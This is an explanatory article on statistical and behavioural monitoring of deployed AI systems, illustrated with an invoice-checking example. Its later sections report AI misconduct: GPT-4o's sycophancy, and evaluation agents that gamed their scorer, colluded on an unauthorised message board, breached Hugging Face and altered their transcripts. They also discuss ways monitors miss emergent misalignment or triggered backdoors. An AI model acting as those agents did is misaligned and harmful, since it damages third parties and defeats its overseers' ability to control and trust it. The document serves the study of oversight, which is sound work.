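| 9 | 24% | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.89 | 4.14 |

The alarm comes on day ten, the fifth day after the jump. If the jump had come on day three, the chart would have had only two normal values for comparison and would probably have missed it. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the normal period before a change the "learning time" and describes it as an important factor in a self-starting chart's performance.

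Confidence values often cluster near 1 and don't follow a normal curve. For such data, *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes a self-starting chart that tracks quantiles, the values below which given shares of the data fall. The chart updates these quantiles with each observation.

### Looking often without more false alarms

If a company tests for a change every week with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, and the tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. GLIDE gives the formula for *t* tests as 1 − (1 − α)^*t*, where α is the false-alarm rate per test, and explains the remedy using the example of a gambler.

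Suppose the company has decided in advance to accept a conflict rate of up to 18%. The gambler starts with one euro and bets that the rate is 23%. Each conflict multiplies the capital by 0.23/0.18, or 1.28, and each invoice without a conflict multiplies it by 0.77/0.82, or 0.94. If the true rate is 18%, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ euros is then at most δ. If the alarm is set at 20 euros, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

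If the rate is 23% from the start, the capital typically reaches 20 euros after about 380 invoices, or two days. But after a stable week at 18%, the gambler typically has less than a tenth of a cent left and needs about 940 more invoices to win back the loss. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its sum never falls below zero. However, it lacks the lifetime guarantee because it will eventually raise a false alarm.

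The gambler's guarantee holds only if the 18% is a real requirement. If it is just the rate seen in week one and the normal rate is 20%, the chance of an eventual false alarm rises from 5% to about 60%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each batch, that all contain the true value at the same time with a probability of at least 1 − δ. GLIDE builds one from bets of the form

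capital = exp(β × S − ψ(β) × V), where ψ(β) = −log(1 − β) − β

S adds up the differences between each batch's result and a prediction made before that batch. V adds up the squares of these differences, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bet is. Because nobody knows the best β in advance, GLIDE averages the capital over all of them. If *u* is the largest S at which this average stays within 1/δ, the lower bound after *t* batches is

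lower bound = average result so far − *u*/*t*

GLIDE applies this bound to error rates calculated from labels, with or without a proxy. The conflict rate is also a share between 0 and 1, so a company could apply the same bound to it without labels.

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, don't need a fixed rate at all. The gambler bets that the order of the cases matters:

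1. Give every invoice a strangeness score, such as one minus engine A's confidence.
2. For each new invoice, let *p* be the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. Break ties at random.
3. Multiply the capital by ε × *p*^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, an invoice stranger than 99% of the others multiplies the capital by 5, and a typical one multiplies it by 0.7. If invoices from before and after any date are interchangeable, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, and Ville's inequality applies from the first invoice. But Xie points out that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and the sources a model uses change. An ordinary rush of foreign invoices at the end of the month could also cause an alarm.

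### Borrowing a threshold from another system

A developer might save time by copying the threshold of a similar system that already has a history. Dubey (2026) tested this with agents in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. His monitor learns from healthy runs to predict what the next step will look like, including its text, tool calls and error messages. It feeds the prediction errors into cumulative-sum charts and sets the alarm threshold using other healthy runs.

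He calibrated the monitor on agents built on one open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and applied it to agents built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, using the same tasks, tools and planned failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents' own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. On 1,882 agent runs from another project, the scores still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but at the chosen threshold the monitor caught only 5% of the failures. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a scoring method from another system, but probably not its threshold.

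Recalibration also requires runs that someone has confirmed were healthy. Dubey could confirm this because his tasks had checkable results. On the first day of a new system, nobody knows which runs are healthy.

Dubey's best results came from checks that need no threshold. One check recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the figures its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after studying these failures, so a later test on 120 new runs is better evidence. In that test, the checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. The invoice company could likewise add up the items on every invoice from the first day. But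 such checks can't detect a wrong figure that is consistent with everything else the agent received.

### Sending the same invoices again

A higher conflict rate may mean that an engine has changed or that the invoices have. The company can tell these causes apart by saving 200 invoices from week one and sending them to all three engines every week.

| | Conflict rate on new invoices is stable | Conflict rate on new invoices has moved |
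|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts on saved invoices are stable** | No sign of a change | The invoices have probably changed |
| **Verdicts on saved invoices have moved** | An engine has changed, with little effect on conflicts so far | An engine has changed, and perhaps the invoices too |

If both have changed, the size of the change on the saved invoices helps identify the cause. If their conflict rate has also risen from 18% to 24%, the changed engine is enough to explain the increase.

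Another advantage of saved invoices is that the company can build their baseline in days rather than weeks. Language models can change their verdict on an identical invoice without any update, so the company needs to know how often this happens. It can send the 200 invoices 20 times in the first few days and count the changes between runs. It is better to spread the runs over different hours, because other customers' requests on the same servers can affect a model's output.

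The methods for detecting changes in rented models work in the same way but use much cheaper inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. The researchers compare the log-probabilities of the possible replies in two periods:

difference = (1/*n*) × Σ |mean log-probability of token *i* in period 1 − the same mean in period 2|

where *n* is the number of different tokens the provider returned. To test whether a difference could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

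The researchers had no confirmed changes from which to set a threshold for their four months of real monitoring. They used a kind of self-starting chart, which compared each 24-hour period with the one before it. It flagged a suspected change only when the difference exceeded the mean of the last 100 differences by 12 standard deviations and also exceeded a fixed minimum. This makes false alarms unlikely, but nobody knows how many changes it missed. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

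*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, a model almost always repeats its top choice, but on a border input it switches between the two tokens. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The researchers find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later compare three new replies per input with that reference.

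Three replies to one tied prompt are all the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged over the five prompts and counted a change only if the replies looked normal for at least four days, then different for at least four more. They found eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

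A change detected with a one-letter prompt may have no effect on invoices, and resending saved invoices can miss a change that affects only other kinds. It makes sense to send the cheap one-letter prompt every hour and the saved invoices whenever that test raises an alarm.

### Three bugs that evaluations missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

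Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the requests they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

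Replaying saved inputs might not have caught the bug early. If requests had been misrouted at random, a replay of 200 saved invoices would have included one or two affected ones when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, too few to stand out from ordinary variation, and about 32 when 16% were. But the routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. As a result, some customers had many bad answers and others had none, and a customer's test might have run entirely on healthy servers.

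The case also shows that a baseline set in the first days of use can be wrong. A customer who launched a system on 31 August could have recorded the degraded answers as normal, and the September repair would then have looked like a fault.

The invoice company has the same problem if all its engines apply an old tax rate from the start. The charts raise no alarm because nothing changes. If engine C then gets the new rate and corrects the 100 shared errors, the conflict rate rises from 18% to 28% and sets off the alarm as the system improves. No statistical method can prevent this, because they all measure only the distance from the baseline. The accountant has to check some unanimous invoices during the baseline weeks, before anyone treats those weeks as normal.

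### What to record from the first day

The company can't recover most of this information later, so it should start recording before it knows which chart it will use:

- for each invoice, the time, the type of invoice, each engine's verdict and confidence, and the invoice itself or a reference to it, as far as privacy rules allow
- the exact model name the provider returned, the prompt, the settings, and the version of any table the engines consulted, such as tax rates
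- the verdicts on the saved invoices, including the repeated runs from the first few days
- every check by the accountant, with the result, the reason for choosing that invoice and its chance of selection
- every alarm, what people found when they investigated it, and every change the company made to the system

The type of invoice is easy to forget, but without it the company can't later calculate a separate baseline for the Polish branch. The log of changes matters too, since Anthropic's engineers did not at first connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

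The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. An invoice checker would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses whether people qualify for a loan generally would. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

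## Whether these signals reveal emergent behaviour

Every alarm described so far monitors a number that somebody decided to record. Emergent behaviour, which nobody specified or tested for, can occur without producing a wrong answer. Suppose engine A can search the company's files and starts to read staff emails about a supplier before it judges an invoice. Its verdicts might even become more accurate. An accountant who checks 60 random verdicts wouldn't notice the change, because a correct "valid" looks the same whether or not A read the emails. To find it, the accountant would also have to look at how A reached its verdicts.

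Since nobody has examples of unforeseen behaviour, researchers can test a monitor only on behaviour they planted or know from an earlier case. A monitor that catches 95% of those examples could still do much worse on behaviour nobody has thought of.

Whether confidence, conflicts and agreement change at all depends largely on how many of the engines behave in the new way.

### When one engine changes

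The three signals are most likely to reveal emergent behaviour when only one engine changes. Suppose engine A starts to pass every invoice whose notes contain "approved by head office". This week 30 of the 1,000 invoices contain it, and 20 of those are faulty. B and C still reject the 20, so the conflict rate rises from 18% to 20%. That is well below the 23.2% that would trigger an alarm with one baseline week.

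The conflict pattern is more useful here than the conflict rate. The number of invoices on which A alone disagrees with the other engines rises from 60 to 80, and 20 of the 80 contain the same phrase. A table sorted by invoice type might not show this, because nobody knew to sort by the phrase, but a person who read through these cases would probably notice it. A's confidence might fall because the phrase and the figures support different verdicts, or rise because the phrase gives A an easy reason to accept.

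Two posts on Futurium, a discussion site of the European Commission, propose other early-warning signs. Ruiz, in *Forensic Early-Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Models*, and Koziol, in *Early Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Systems*, list nearly the same five:

- contradictions between a model's text, code and reasoning
- different interpretations of an identical prompt
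- varying results on tasks that should have a stable one
- shortened explanations or skipped steps
- remarks such as "Let me verify this" in place of an answer

These proposals are untested, and neither post gives data. The company could try the first sign with little effort by asking an engine to judge an invoice in words and to write code that calculates the tax, then comparing the two. The last sign looks weak, since many current models routinely check their own work. In a reply below his post, Ruiz argues that a model can become unstable while its answers still look correct, in which case comparing answers would miss the change.

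### When every copy changes together

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released it because results from its stored tests generally looked good and a small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The stored tests cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things.

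Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. When the testers' impressions conflicted with good quantitative results, the company relied on the results.

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

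OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. If that is right, the A/B test partly measured the agreeableness that training had rewarded, so a high approval score was weak evidence that the model had improved.

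OpenAI gives no figures for the model's confidence or its agreement with other models, so its account does not show how those signals would have behaved. But every copy of the updated model had changed in the same way, so running it five times on one question would probably have produced five flattering answers, and self-consistency would have stayed high. A comparison with the previous version might have shown a difference if the test included questions that a flattering model answers differently.

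The same could happen with invoices. Suppose the company trains all three engines on ratings from its purchasing department, whose staff like invoices to go through quickly. All three become more lenient, and the conflict rate falls from 18% to 12%. A manager who wanted fewer conflicts may take this as good news, but a chart with two limits raises an alarm because the rate is below the lower limit of 12.8%. It would not raise one if the rate fell only to 14%.

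After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to spot checks by people who use the model interactively
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release

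A test for sycophancy helps only against sycophancy. Spot checks and volunteers are the more relevant changes here, because people can object to behaviour that no test measures.

### When the behaviour arises between engines

Engines can also develop a behaviour together that none of them would show alone. Suppose engine A writes "amounts checked" in an invoice's notes, and engine B, which can read the notes, stops checking the amounts itself. Each note and each verdict looks normal. Agreement between A and B rises, although only one engine now checks the amounts instead of two.

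The largest known case is much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

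Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They mostly hoped to find clues about the scoring in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

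The agents' contact with each other began with harmless-looking notes. On 12 May, an agent in an earlier training run left a message asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. A monitor that judged each message by its content would have had little reason to flag this one, but many of the later messages openly discussed cheating.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, but it detected the attack itself only after it had ended:

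| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The company did not yet understand the wider implications |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
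| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity made a shared software service unavailable, and a monitoring alert followed | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weakness it had found; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity, six days after the attack had ended | It connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day and began containment |

The warnings before the attack came from network activity, an outage and people who happened to look, not from the agents' confidence or conflicts between their answers. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to the alert on 5 July did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen it in May.

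Agreement among the agents was no safeguard, because more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Anyone reading the agents' reasoning could therefore have seen much of the evidence.

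The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure their full ability. OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they think it likely that OpenAI's classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked many of the actions. If so, a monitor for known misuse can sometimes stop unforeseen behaviour, like this cooperation between agents, when it includes a familiar harmful step such as breaking into a server. Such a monitor wouldn't help with A's note and B's skipped check, since neither contains a step that anyone has learned to look for.

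### Comparing an agent's internal state with trusted runs

A developer who runs an open model can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces a word. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used activations to detect silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but raises no error and replies politely.

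Their monitor first records the activations from runs known to have succeeded. For each of the *d* numbers, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all steps of these runs. It then scores every step *t* of a new run by its typical distance from the mean:

*z*ₜ = √((1/*d*) × Σ ((*h*ₜᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

where *h*ₜᵢ is the *i*th number at step *t*. If a model had just three such numbers and they were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means, *z* would be √(9/3), or 1.7. The real models have several thousand. A run's score is its highest *z*, and the monitor flags the run if this is above the level that 10% of the trusted runs exceed.

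The main test used 660 runs of a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop, of which only 64 had succeeded.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from trusted runs | 0.551 |
| A language model asked whether the run had failed | 0.433 |

The language model did badly because it labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and the probabilities it gave for that label didn't rank the runs any better. The activation distance reached only 0.624 on failures without even a tool error, and Naagarajan and Streif call this the honest figure for failures that leave no visible trace.

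The method is described as label-free because it needs no examples of failure, but it does need runs that somebody knows were successful. The ranking held when about 30% of the reference runs were failures. Using the first week's runs unchecked would still have been a mistake in the main test, where about 90% of the runs were failures. The reference runs also have to come from the same kind of task, and they may not work as a reference for a different agent.

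Most alerts are false when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail. At the 10% setting, the monitor flags about 32 of them along with 95 good runs, so a quarter of its alerts are right. If only ten runs fail, 6% of its alerts are right. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs a person reads first.

The monitor can also miss emergent behaviour, because it measures distance from runs that achieved their goal, and an agent can achieve its goal in an unwanted way. If engine A was already reading staff emails during the trusted runs, reading them counts as normal.

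### Tracking traits while a model is being trained

Some emergent behaviour appears before launch, when a developer fine-tunes a model by training it further on their own examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure computer code began to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The training loss, the number developers usually watch during training, gives little indication of it.

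Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, look for it in the activations. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the model instructions that express a trait and instructions that contradict it, with 150 combinations of instruction and question on each side. The difference between the two average activations is the trait's direction.
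2. After every ten training steps, save the model and run it on 115 neutral prompts. Average the activations.
3. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start. The result is seven numbers.
4. Feed the seven numbers to a small statistical model that predicts what share of the fine-tuned model's answers are misaligned. Raise an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

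The researchers tested the monitor on 468 saved versions of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three datasets not used to develop the monitor. It missed four of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and gave five false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous versions.

The alarm rarely gave advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the misaligned behaviour in four, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main use is to help a developer decide when to run a more expensive test of the model's answers.

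The low error rates depend on a large amount of reference data. To fit the statistical model in step 4, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models 48 times, partly on deliberately harmful examples, and had GPT-4o grade the answers of 624 saved versions. In a later analysis, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous versions after they removed all datasets with harmful advice from an enlarged reference set. It missed 68% when they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, the only one left that had made all four models clearly misaligned. The monitor can detect misalignment caused by unfamiliar data, but it seems to need examples of strong misalignment in its reference data.

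The monitor's performance also depends on the training method. The main tests used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous versions, although the activations had moved in nearly the same directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes less reassuring related work on a larger model, in which movement along a "misaligned persona" direction weakened as the added set of weights grew and reversed when all the weights were trained. The two experiments used different directions and model sizes, so both results may hold, but a developer shouldn't assume that a direction found with one training method works with another.

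Neutral prompts may also miss behaviour that appears only with a trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only when a prompt resembles their training data. Some common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests but did not remove it on such prompts. Nghiem and colleagues have not tested their monitor on deliberately hidden behaviour, and it was unreliable on models already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

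### Reading a random sample of transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the engine's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. People can read transcripts without having trusted runs or a prior idea of what might go wrong. A reader who sees that A opened a staff email can object at once, even though nobody had listed that as a risk.

The sample should include runs that no monitor has flagged. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received 1,196 from a broader search for any contact with the message board, and significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. Even the broader search could find only agents that had used a message board people already knew about.

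A small random sample can reveal a lot about how agents influence each other. In 30 randomly chosen runs, Wijk and colleagues found nine in which an agent had received work that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 15% to 49%, but a precise figure isn't needed to show that supposedly isolated agents were receiving work from one agent among them.

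The invoice company would need two hours a week to read 20 random transcripts at six minutes each. Over four weeks, it would have about an 80% chance of reading at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance would be 8%.

Long transcripts are much harder to read. Many in the OpenAI case ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in model use over six days. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could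 not rule out that it had misled them.

Transcripts can also be false. About 7% of those in the investigation contained tool calls that agents had altered. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed less obvious alterations. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, and the investigators could not establish why.

Reading transcripts also achieves nothing if nobody passes on what they find. At OpenAI, people saw the message board in May and again in June. A company that samples transcripts should decide beforehand who will be told about an odd one and who has the authority to stop the engines.

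### Counting actions, messages and tool calls

Counts take almost no resources to collect and cover every run. They also work when an engine's text looks normal or is too long to read. In the test by Naagarajan and Streif, the number of steps alone reached an AUROC of 0.716, not far below the 0.787 for activations. A customer who rents a model can count steps without access to its internals. However, the AUROC for step count was 0.769 on the airline task and only 0.585 on the shop task.

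The company can set the alarm threshold for some counts before launch. An engine that only checks invoices has no reason to send email, so the permitted number of emails is zero and the first one raises an alarm. The same applies to messages between engines that should work separately. The permitted number was also zero in the OpenAI case, where a later analysis found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main board. The agents wrote their messages into folder names in a shared software service, so a count of emails or chat messages would have missed them. Somebody would have had to count the activity in that service instead. The heavy use that made the service unavailable on 4 July suggests the totals were unusual, though neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues claims that such a count would have prevented the attack.

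Other counts need a baseline from operation. Suppose engine A normally averages 2.0 tool calls per invoice, with a standard deviation of 0.8. It then starts opening a staff email for one invoice in five, which raises the average to 2.2. Three calls on a single invoice are not unusual, but over a day's 200 invoices the rise in the average is more than three standard errors, even if the baseline comes from only one week.

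The count doesn't show what the extra calls were for. They could be a new and sensible way to check delivery dates. To find out, the company has to read what A did on some of the invoices with extra calls. It also still needs the random transcripts to catch behaviour that replaces one tool call with another, since that leaves the total at 2.0.
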